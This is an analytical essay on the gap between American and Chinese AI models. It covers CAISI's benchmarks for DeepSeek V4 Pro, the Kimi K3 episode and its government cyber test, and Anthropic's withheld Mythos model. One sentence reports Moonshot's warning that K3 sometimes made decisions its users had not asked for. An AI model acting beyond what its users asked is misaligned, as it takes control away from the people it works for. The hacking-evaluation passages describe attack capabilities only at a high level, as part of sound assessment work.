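CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and one of its most damaging tests was private. A commenter in a forum thread, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, thought DeepSeek had probably tuned its model for public benchmarks, but also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. The commenter added that a tester could tilt the results by overlooking more bugs in one side's runs, and thought a Chinese tester might reach the opposite conclusion.

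Part of this objection is mistaken. The commenter counted CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but CAISI describes it as public, so others can run it. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an independent foundation, and V4 Pro was 33 points behind on it. OpenAI developed two of the nine tests, FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, and V4 Pro did nearly as well as OpenAI's model on both. Only PortBench is both private and the government's own. V4 Pro also did badly on two other tests, which makes deliberate bias in PortBench's design less likely.

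CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, to address the worry about selection. This prevents a tester from dropping tests that favour the other side, but it does not show that the list was balanced, since a tester can know in advance which tests American models do well on. CAISI found that V4 Pro was good value for money after finding the opposite about V3.1, which is some evidence that it does not publish only what suits Washington.

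The small number of tests is a more serious problem. Hacking and abstract reasoning each had one benchmark and a fifth of the weight, and PortBench shared another fifth with SWE-Bench Verified. Going by those nine tests, the three where V4 Pro did worst had about half of the weight in the combined score. CAISI had also run only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. Two months later, the tests listed for GLM-5.2 included no abstract reasoning, so the difference between V4 Pro's eight months and GLM-5.2's six may come partly from the change of tests.

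*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) raises a further doubt, because AI benchmark data often differ from the data such methods usually handle. An examination board can estimate a question's difficulty from thousands of students, whereas CAISI had 35 models, many of them successive versions from the same few companies.

On 30 April 2026, the day before CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points. Two other Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and one from the phone maker Xiaomi, had 54 each, and GPT-5.5 led with 60. CAISI's table for V4 Pro included neither of the other Chinese models, so the two rankings do not directly contradict each other, but they show how easily the order of models a few points apart can change.

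CAISI is unlikely to have made a basic mistake in setting up V4 Pro. It downloaded the weights, ran them on servers it rented with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and measured 90% on GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek had reported 90.1%. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions that a model can answer without tools, so this result doesn't show how well CAISI ran the model as an agent. On SWE-Bench Verified, which does require an agent, DeepSeek had reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI says that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's, probably because of its instructions, agent software and token budgets.

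CAISI gave every model the same agent software and budgets, which is fair in one sense but may hold back some models more than others. In the GLM-5.2 tests, it also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure the most they could do, so those scores describe versions that the public cannot use. The set-up may also affect newer claims. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on its September model, gives it 74.2% on a software test against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, but reports a remaining gap in hacking. Running PortBench on DeepSeek's models with agent software and budgets that DeepSeek chose would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the models and how much from the set-up.

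## Kimi K3 in July 2026: a second alarm and a faster test

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers published their first scores for K3 on 23 July, a week after its release. After DeepSeek released R1, the American government had taken more than eight months to publish its first scores.

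### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any open-weight model before it. Like DeepSeek's models, it uses a mixture-of-experts design, activating only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot AI gave scores on 35 benchmarks in its release post, *Kimi K3* (2026), but wrote that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot also admitted a "noticeable gap in user experience" and warned that K3 sometimes made decisions its users had not asked for.

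*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Six of the 12 wins over Fable 5 were by a point or less, and Moonshot had written two of those 12 tests. The 35 tests included 24 of vision or agent work and none of hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

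Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July. Until then, outsiders could use K3 only through the company's own apps and its paid interface. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on the first day that people had been using the model for only hours, and that early scores and viral demonstrations might overstate its reliability.

### The first week

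On Friday 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third with 57 points, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and six points above GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. K3 also took first place for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told reporters that K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year" (Fortune, 2026).

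David Sacks, by then co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, wrote on X that the Arena result was "concerning". He blamed bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks had opposed such rules for years, and five weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed safety tests. As with the alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project, it is hard to separate his concern about the result from its usefulness to his case against regulation.

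Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further than Sacks, writing that the gap had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Chip shares, already falling, fell again.

Over the weekend, Sacks attacked Anthropic for the restrictions it builds into its models. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called OpenAI's Dean Ball a "supreme idiot" for disagreeing with Sacks, according to *What will the White House do about China’s new open weight AI* (Nusca, 2026). Nusca called the episode "the shock of DeepSeek R1 all over again".

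On Tuesday 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but not theft, and could sanction foreign companies that copied American models. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported him saying that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. On Wednesday the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, in a post quoted by Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Moonshot denied it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that by Friday the administration was treating small-scale or authorised distillation as normal and copying through fraudulent accounts as theft.

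### The test of 23 July

The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July, a day after Kratsios's accusation. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The other is a simulated company network that a model must work through in 32 steps.

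| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 tasks) | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Simulated network, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was the best open-weight model on both tests, but it scored closer to GLM-5.2 than to the leading American models. Its score was about 15% of the way from GLM-5.2's to theirs on ExploitBench and about a third of the way on the network test. On ExploitBench, K3 did not reach the most serious stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

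K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest publicly released models completed it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better measure. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone had given it a way in. The test network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize K3 for setting off alarms.

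The assessment had several limits, most of which the institutes acknowledged. It covered only hacking. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, whose 41 tasks all concern the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The institutes had tested the other models on more tasks and more kinds of task, so K3's margin of error was wider. They had run only selected tests because of how K3 was hosted, and its weights would not be released for another four days. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models in the average. Without the names, it is difficult to express the gap in months.

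As in CAISI's GLM-5.2 tests, the testers ran the American models with safeguards switched off. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal, the gap between K3 and the public version of an American model may therefore be smaller than the tested gap of 32% to 76%.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a wider study from the same month, found that GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the simulated network as one released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. K3 did not reach the most serious stage on any ExploitBench task, which suggests that open models had not made similar jumps by July.

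Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, cited the report as showing that K3 remained behind America's leading models, without mentioning that it covered only hacking. He was probably right about K3 in general. But hacking was one of the subjects in which Chinese models had done worst in CAISI's earlier tests, so it was a poor guide to K3's performance in other subjects.

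### Whether anyone should have been surprised

Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, argued in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about what people should have expected. He estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. He thought its size explained many of its gains and Moonshot would not soon be able to repeat the step up. His main evidence was a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which was "exactly on the Chinese trend line".

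Mowshowitz also explained why each release looks like a leap. Chinese companies seem to fall a day further behind every day they release nothing, then catch up all at once, even if their underlying rate of progress hasn't changed. He counted ten releases between R1 and K3 that might have set off the same alarm, including GPT-5, which disappointed people and so made China look closer. He also had a stake in the argument, because he thinks such alarms encourage American companies to drop their safety precautions.

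scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 for K3 on Epoch's scale, between the scores of two American models from earlier in the year, which makes the lag 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting straight lines to each country's best models gives a lag of 6.1 months. Both estimates fall within the range of lags that Epoch AI had found since 2023. People who had guessed K3's score beforehand, including scaling01, had mostly guessed a little too high.

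"Exactly" is too strong, though. The score drew partly on results Moonshot had reported itself, and its 90% margin runs from 153.9 to 158.2, which is almost four months of progress at the index's usual pace of 14 points a year. The choice of index matters even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, about half the 2.9 months the trend lines gave, and thought K3 might be a break in the trend. That index gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short programming tasks, which Moonshot had concentrated on.

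K3 surprised some well-informed people. According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among those who had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. Whether K3 proved them wrong depends on what counts as approaching. On Epoch's scale, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, within the quarter Musk had suggested.

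Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects made the best case that K3 was news. He thought it had cut the gap to the frontier to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine, and that no open model had come so close since DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. DeepSeek had quickly copied one new idea, the reasoning model, while Moonshot had improved everything at once, including its data, model design and tools, which is harder to dismiss as lucky timing.

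K3's results on office work support Lambert. Artificial Analysis has a held-out benchmark of long tasks that end in a spreadsheet, a presentation or a design. On 21 July, its *Kimi K3* (2026) gave K3 a rating of 1543, second to Fable 5's 1574. On the usual scale for such ratings, Fable 5 would beat K3 in about 54% of direct comparisons, and K3 would beat Opus 4.8 in about three out of four. But K3 took almost an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5, and cost $10.57, more than Opus 4.8.

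Jack Clark of Anthropic described K3 in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) as the latest sign that Chinese companies were closing the gap at the frontier, but he suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its wider abilities. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the hacking results published three days later fit his suspicion.

The trend-line argument is sound for overall ability. An official who had followed Epoch's index could have expected a Chinese model about five or six months behind in the summer of 2026, but could not have learned from the index which company would build it or that the company would give the weights away. Even predictable progress by a rival may be a serious problem, especially if the trend is steep.

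### After the weights came out

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, as promised, Just Security reported. They came with a custom licence and a technical report, according to TechInformed. Moonshot recommended running K3 on 64 or more linked AI chips, which puts it out of reach of most individuals but not of companies, governments or well-funded criminals.

UK AISI had said it would run its wider set of hacking tests on K3 once the weights were out. On 12 August the two institutes updated their joint assessment, but they still based their estimate of K3's ability on ExploitBench alone. Neither institute seems to have published a broader test of K3 since, or any test of its successors. The only government evaluation of K3 therefore covers one subject, and the testers did it before they could download the model.

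By mid-September, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed K3 down to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026). In July, scaling01 had suspected that American companies were holding back stronger models because they were unsure of the law. The later releases are consistent with that suspicion, but also with ordinary progress.

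Foreign testers may not always get the weights of Chinese models. On 17 July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China should encourage open source. Four days later, Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some Chinese AI. If it imposes them, foreign testers will have less to test than they had with K3.

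### Faster tests, in the same order

The American government now tests Chinese models much sooner after their release than it did in 2025:

| Model | Released | First published CAISI results | Time taken | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days | 19 benchmarks, including security and political content |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | December 2025 | 25–55 days | Hacking, software, mathematics, knowledge, censorship |
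| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About a week | Nine benchmarks in five subjects |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Two tests of hacking |

Most of the improvement in testing had come before K3. CAISI tested V4 Pro about as quickly and far more broadly, but DeepSeek had released that model's weights immediately. A careful test of a model that nobody outside the company has seen before probably can't take much less than a week. Private testers were faster. Artificial Analysis had results in a day, and Epoch AI published its first scores while scaling01 was still writing.

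The alarm also came faster than it had after R1, when it took a week. In July 2026, Sacks reacted within a day, Bessent brought up sanctions on the fifth day and Kratsios made his accusation on the sixth. The first government test still came after the alarm, but the wait between them fell from 246 days to six.

A quicker test would not necessarily have prevented the alarm, because people already had enough evidence on 17 July to doubt that America's lead was gone. Moonshot had written that K3 trailed two American models, and Artificial Analysis had ranked it third. The people who raised the alarm compared a single Arena ranking with a lag that CAISI had calculated from nine tests. They misread public facts, much as others had misread DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. Cost caused less trouble this time. K3 cost $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol,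 so nobody could easily argue that Moonshot had made frontier AI almost free.

By the end of the week, officials had better evidence than in 2025. Eight days after R1's release, Washington had little more than DeepSeek's own account of the model, whereas eight days after K3's release it had scores from two governments and several private testers. By then the administration was accusing Moonshot of copying Fable 5, but the scores had no bearing on that charge because a hacking test measures how well a model attacks a network, not where it learned to do so.

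## Models that are announced but withheld: China's view of ChatGPT and Claude Mythos

American and British testers could score Kimi K3 within a week of its release because Moonshot was selling access to it. Chinese assessors could not do the same with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and shared with selected organisations but did not offer to the public or to anyone in China. Earlier American successes had been easier to judge from outside, because millions of people in China had watched AlphaGo play and Chinese engineers could try ChatGPT.

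### Chinese companies could try ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but did not offer it in China, where many people got around the restriction with foreign phone numbers and internet connections. The main ideas behind ChatGPT were already public. OpenAI had described GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT's model, in 2020, and in early 2022 it published its method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. As with AlphaGo, many people overlooked the strength of a published method until they saw what it could do.

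Chinese companies hurried to build their own chatbots. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until the end of August. Regulators caused much of the delay that year. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, recalled in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months while officials wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, which were in effect licences. Most of the required testing still concerns political and social content.

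ChatGPT also affected how China's leaders saw their own companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the leaders' confidence after DeepSeek's R1 as a big change from the period just after ChatGPT, and says Chinese developers' success seems to have surprised them. If so, Beijing had also underrated DeepSeek, even though it had much better access to the company than any foreigner did.

### What Anthropic published about Mythos

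In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, that would use Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software received access. Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, so Chinese readers had good reason to think China's exclusion was deliberate.

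Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three of them:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, lay in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times.
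- Several flaws in the core of Linux, used together, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

Chinese specialists could check these three flaws because the makers had already fixed them, and changes to open-source software are public. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the string. Once the makers fix a flaw, Anthropic can publish its description, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the description existed in April. This would prove that Anthropic knew about the flaw by then, but not that the model found it without help. It also would not show how many false alarms and failed attempts there were for each success.

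Anthropic also published a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, which it had never done before for a model it was not releasing generally. Mythos had reached the top of many objectively scored tests, so the company was relying more on its staff's judgement. It had also found mistakes late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. Chinese readers therefore had to rely on an estimate that Anthropic considered uncertain.

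Some outsiders, including government bodies, had tested the model. The US National Security Agency had access to it, according to a source quoted in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), and its British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI. In July, UK AISI described the model's hacking ability as a large jump. That assessment supports Anthropic's account better than anything the company published itself, but Chinese officials had to rely on a foreign government for it.

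### The "reverse DeepSeek" moment

Most Chinese commentators believed Anthropic's claims about Mythos. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated reactions from the days after the announcement, found few people loudly doubting them. Many Chinese programmers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, although the company did not officially offer it in China. They knew how good the earlier models were, so they had reason to trust the company about the next one. Experience with earlier models is weaker evidence, however, when a company claims an unusually large improvement.

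Commentators disagreed more about why Anthropic was withholding the model. A writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision as the most cautious way to reveal something dangerous. Founder Park, a related publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic charging companies protection money. Cyber Zen Heart, an influencer, thought the safety concerns were genuine but that Anthropic was also trying to control prices and customers. The system card lends the commercial explanation a little support by stating that Anthropic's safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. But Anthropic was also giving up general sales and offering up to $100 million of free use.

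Since ChatGPT, people had assumed that the leading companies would sell their best models to tens of millions of customers. Founder Park's more important argument was that if those companies stopped, laboratories trailing them could no longer distil the best models and would find it harder even to learn how those models solved problems.

Some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek" moment, according to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*. In January 2025 Americans had learned that a Chinese company was closer than they thought, and now the Chinese were learning that America's best companies were still ahead. But Americans who doubted DeepSeek's R1 could download and test it, while Mythos was withheld.

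Writers closer to the state drew larger conclusions. Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, called the organisations with access an "exclusive AI club" and argued that China had to develop technology it could control. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the state security ministry. Li wrote that models like Mythos could penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and defence. Anthropic had reported flaws in software that all these sectors use, and such flaws would make attacks easier, but its announcement described no attack on a bank or a power grid. Li's case for self-reliance matched existing Chinese policy, so the article is weak evidence that Mythos changed anyone's mind.

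Analysts at the market research firm IDC China also considered Mythos a serious threat to Chinese companies, according to Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting. Another commentator compared China to someone sharpening swords while an opponent set up a machine gun.

On June 9th Anthropic publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Three days later the American government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Zhipu (Z.ai) immediately announced a new open model. Its co-founder Jie Tang said it would launch at 5:21, apparently a mocking reference to the time when Anthropic received the order.

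Thorbecke thought the ban had exposed the fragility of American dominance, but also wrote that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had been widening that year. The ban made Chinese models look more reliable, but not more capable. Customers were already buying them. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most-used models on OpenRouter the week before had all been Chinese.

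### What officials said and what they reportedly did

Chinese officials said little about Mythos in public, so most accounts of their reaction come from journalists quoting unnamed people. In the best-known episode, at a Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic to give Beijing access to the model, and Anthropic refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of the New York Times story, attributes this to people briefed on the conversation. The request was not a formal one from the Chinese government. American officials were almost certain that Beijing had approved it, but the article gives no evidence that it had. The Chinese embassy said it knew nothing of the exchange, and Anthropic declined to comment.

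Chinese officials also argued that they needed access to find flaws in their own critical infrastructure. This is reasonable, because many Chinese systems run the same software as American ones, but a model that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

By May, Mythos had helped push AI up the agenda for President Trump's visit to Beijing, according to analysts cited in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. But it was hard to tell how worried China's leaders were. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* had heard conflicting accounts from people who dealt with different parts of the bureaucracy. Some said the officials they dealt with saw Mythos as one more cyber problem, while others said theirs seemed shaken.

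In July, sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities feared Washington might use Mythos against China. In August, Bloomberg's sources said that officials saw such models as possible offensive weapons and were preparing countermeasures in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* and Stan's (2026) *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* both relied on that Bloomberg report, so neither independently confirms it.

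Yuyuantantian, a social media account that is linked to the state broadcaster and often signals official thinking, made the clearest public statement before September. On 30 August it demanded that, before any "substantive" talks, the United States prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

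| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic announced Mythos and limited access to it | Anthropic's own documents |
| A Chinese think tank asked for access and Anthropic refused | Unnamed people briefed on the conversation |
| Chinese officials feared that Washington would use Mythos against China | Unnamed sources, in two separate press reports |
| Beijing drew up possible countermeasures | Unnamed sources, in one press report |
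| Yuyuantantian demanded equal disclosure and audit rules | A public post |
| The state security minister warned that Claude and GPT could help attackers | His own article, September 2026 |
| A group linked to China obtained access to Mythos | An unexplained White House suspicion, reported in the press |

The suspicion in the last row became public in June. Fortune (2026), citing another publication, reported that it was unclear what evidence the White House had. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company.

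### When China would have its own Mythos

In June, Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of 2026. The American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027, according to the ChinaTalk podcast, and scaling01 projected March 2027 from Epoch AI's index. These dates are up to nine, about ten and about eleven months after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models was seven months, so none of the three forecasts required an unusually quick catch-up.

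Tang had a company to promote, and it isn't clear what would count as "on a par". A Chinese developer can compare its model's scores with those Anthropic published, but it cannot run both models on a new set of tasks. UK AISI and CAISI are better placed to do that. Checking a claim from Beijing to have matched Mythos would therefore depend partly on American and British testers, who would need access to the Chinese model.

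### What each kind of release lets outsiders learn

How much a foreign government can learn about a model depends mainly on how the developer releases it:

| What the developer does | What a foreign assessor can examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | The model itself, with any test and for as long as needed | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Sells access | The model's answers, on the developer's terms | Kimi K3 before 27 July 2026 |
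| Announces the model but withholds it | The developer's report and any tests by chosen outsiders | Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Uses it only in-house | Nothing about the model, apart from leaks and indirect signs | Mythos Preview when Anthropic's staff first used it, in February 2026 |

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company revealed this in the system card, but it could have said nothing. The delay affects any estimate of how far behind a rival is. Suppose a Chinese company had matched Mythos on 31 December 2026:

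| Starting point | Date | Resulting lag |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 24 February 2026 | 10.2 months |
| Announcement | 7 April 2026 | 8.8 months |
| Public release of the version with safeguards | 9 June 2026 | 6.7 months |

The first and last figures differ by three and a half months, half the average lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models. Both are correct, but the first is closer to what a government would want to know about its rival's laboratories, while the last describes when the public could use such a model.

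Americans have the same difficulty with China. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not public, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Hidden Chinese models can only make the gap smaller than it appears. The gap is larger if American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones, and Anthropic was holding back a good deal in the spring of 2026.

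A company can also use an internal model to help develop the next one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. A rival government might care more about such a speedup than about hacking, and no outsider could check it. Americans may soon have the same problem with Chinese developers. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads model development at Xiaomi, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year.

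### If Beijing withholds its best models

So far Washington has had the easier task, since the leading Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, but that may change. In July 2026 three people told Reuters that China's commerce ministry had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) carried the report and added that the rules might apply only to future models and that it was unclear whether they would take effect.

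There is one published clue to what the rules might look like. In May, Chinese legal experts discussed open-source AI at a round table, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models off the public market or restrict them to users in China. Their proposal was not government policy, and Moonshot still published K3's weights at the end of July.

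Without downloadable weights, Washington would lose several ways of assessing Chinese models. CAISI had downloaded V4 Pro and run it on rented servers, where DeepSeek could neither see the questions nor change the model. Anyone with the weights can also count them, which is how outsiders judged that DeepSeek's claimed training cost was plausible. Assessors can also run later years' tests on a downloaded model, which lets them measure progress on one scale. Without K3's weights, the British and American institutes had been able to run only selected tests.

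If Beijing cut off paid access as well, American assessors would depend on developers' own scores, which tend to be higher than independent ones, and on whatever agents or users inside China could tell them. If China secretly kept its best models at home and released weaker ones, the measured lag would grow even if its laboratories had not slowed down. American officials might then wrongly credit export controls for the increase.

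ChinaTalk's essay *China's Mythos Moment*, which shares its title with the newsletter's podcast, imagined three paths for a Chinese model of this strength. The developer might publish it as usual, the government might give ministries and trusted companies access first, or the model might stay inside laboratories and ministries, with outsiders hearing only rumours. Sheehan expected something like the second, followed by a slow move towards open weights. China already requires developers to test models and give the internet regulator access before release, and he thought officials would add tests of hacking ability. The regulator would then know how strong a model was months before any foreign tester could.

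### What a data centre can and cannot show

When assessors cannot examine a model, they can look for the buildings where a company might have trained it. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that assessors can recognise such a building in satellite images by its cooling equipment if it uses more than about 10 megawatts. Ten thousand H100 chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

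Smaller sites look ordinary. The last column below shows the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 divided by the number of chips, assuming H100s would need about as many hours as DeepSeek's H800s.

| H100-class chips | Power | What a satellite would see | Time to train V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant on a small building | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Nearly 4 months |
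| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Possibly just a 12-metre container | Over 3 years |

Even 1,000 chips could therefore have trained V3 in a few months. Today's frontier models need far more computing, so a search for large sites is still useful. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer might split a large training run across several sites with around 5,000 chips each, all below the 10-megawatt line.

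The 10-megawatt line is uncertain because it comes from one open-source study, in which a program that sorted satellite pictures found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies have better pictures and other sources, so they may be able to find smaller sites. A state that deliberately hid its chips would make the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

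Even with a perfect map of data centres, an analyst could estimate only how much computing a company could do in a month, which sets a rough ceiling on the size of its training runs. The same chips can train a model, serve customers or run a hedge fund's trades, and the building looks much the same in each case. A model's ability also depends on data and methods. Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek did for V3, yet V3 did better on DeepSeek's own tests. Satellite images of Anthropic's data centres in March 2026 could not have shown that the company had a model that found flaws in every major operating system.

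Governments could learn more if they agreed to test each other's models without handing over the weights. Scher and Thiergart describe chips with a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, which keeps the model hidden from the testers and the test questions hidden from the developer. They doubt existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. The testers would also need proof that the model in the protected area was the one the developer used, and neither side could test a model whose existence the other had not admitted.

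## Official estimates and the uses made of them

American intelligence agencies have sources on China's AI that outside testers lack, but they publish few of their conclusions. Their main public statement is the annual threat assessment that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, produces under the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021. Politicians arguing about China have mostly used estimates from outside the agencies of the gap between American and Chinese AI, and have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

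### Three years of threat assessments

The China chapter of ODNI's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment*, published in early 2024 before DeepSeek released V2, names AI among five fields that Beijing was prioritising. In it, US intelligence agencies noted that the Chinese military was researching AI for missile guidance and target detection. They did not compare Chinese AI models with American ones, although they made such comparisons for other technologies. They judged that China "now rivals the United States" in DNA-sequencing equipment, and that it would struggle to mass-produce the most advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

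The 2025 assessment came out in March, two months after R1. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the assessment's judgement that China had a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" to become the "most influential AI power by 2030". This describes an aim, which the Chinese government had published in 2017.

AI received far more attention in March 2026. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and repeated that it aimed to lead the world by 2030. It added that China was spreading AI at home and abroad using its talent, data, government money and foreign partners. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, gave the House intelligence committee this judgement in almost the same words on 19 March (Gabbard (2026), *DNI Gabbard Opening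 Statement*).

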